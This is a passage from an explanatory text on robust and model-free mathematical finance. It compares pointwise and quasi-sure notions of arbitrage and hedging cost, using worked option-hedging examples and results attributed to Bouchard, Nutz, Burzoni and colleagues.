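The pointwise order can also make the absence of arbitrage almost automatic. Bouchard and Nutz consider share prices that can take any real value at every date. If a strategy makes a profit on some path, its gain first becomes positive at some date. Another possible path is identical until the date before, then moves by the same amount in the opposite direction and stays constant. The strategy loses money on this second path, so it is not an arbitrage. No starting price, however unreasonable, allows arbitrage in this model.

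Option prices can replace some of the information that priors would provide. Suppose tomorrow's price can again be any nonnegative number, but traders can buy an option for $2 that pays the amount by which the price exceeds $110. A seller of the option with the $100 threshold can then buy 1/11 of a share for $9.09 and 10/11 of the traded option for $1.82. If tomorrow's price *S* is above $110, the hedge pays

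*S*/11 + (10/11)(*S* − 110) = *S* − 100,

which is exactly what the seller owes. At $110 it pays $10, and at lower prices it pays at least as much as the seller owes. One traded option has reduced the hedging cost from $100 to $10.91 without any judgement about probabilities. The result does depend on finding someone who will sell that option at $2.

The definition of a relevant payoff also matters more without priors. Suppose a share costs $1 and pays 1 + *w* dollars, where the state *w* can be any number from 0 to 1. Buying it with borrowed money yields a profit in every state except 0, so the market has an arbitrage if a gain in one state is relevant. If a payoff is relevant only when it is at least some fixed positive amount in every state, there is no arbitrage, and the point mass on state 0 is a pricing measure. Burzoni and colleagues show that ruling out arbitrage in this second sense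 guarantees only that some pricing functional exists, whereas ruling it out in the first sense guarantees that every state has positive probability under at least one pricing measure.

### How the two approaches connect

The quasi-sure order becomes the pointwise order when no measure is ruled out. Boistard and colleagues report that earlier work also went in the other direction, proving the two approaches equivalent under certain regularity assumptions if the modeller may choose which states or price paths to consider.

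Burzoni and colleagues prove a version for individual payoffs in markets with finitely many trading dates and no quasi-sure arbitrage. Under technical conditions on the state space, the quasi-sure hedging cost of a payoff equals its pointwise hedging cost after a suitable polar event is removed, so the priors matter only for determining which states a hedge need not cover. In the call option example, it is enough to remove the prices that every prior rules out.

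But the states to remove may depend on the payoff. In the market where a share pays 2*w* dollars and the only prior is uniform, a bet on state 0.75 has a hedging cost of zero. The pointwise order gives the same cost if state 0.75 is removed. A bet on state 0.6 requires removing state 0.6, and so on for every other state. Each state is polar on its own, but removing all of them would leave no market, so no single set of remaining states gives the right hedging cost for every bet.
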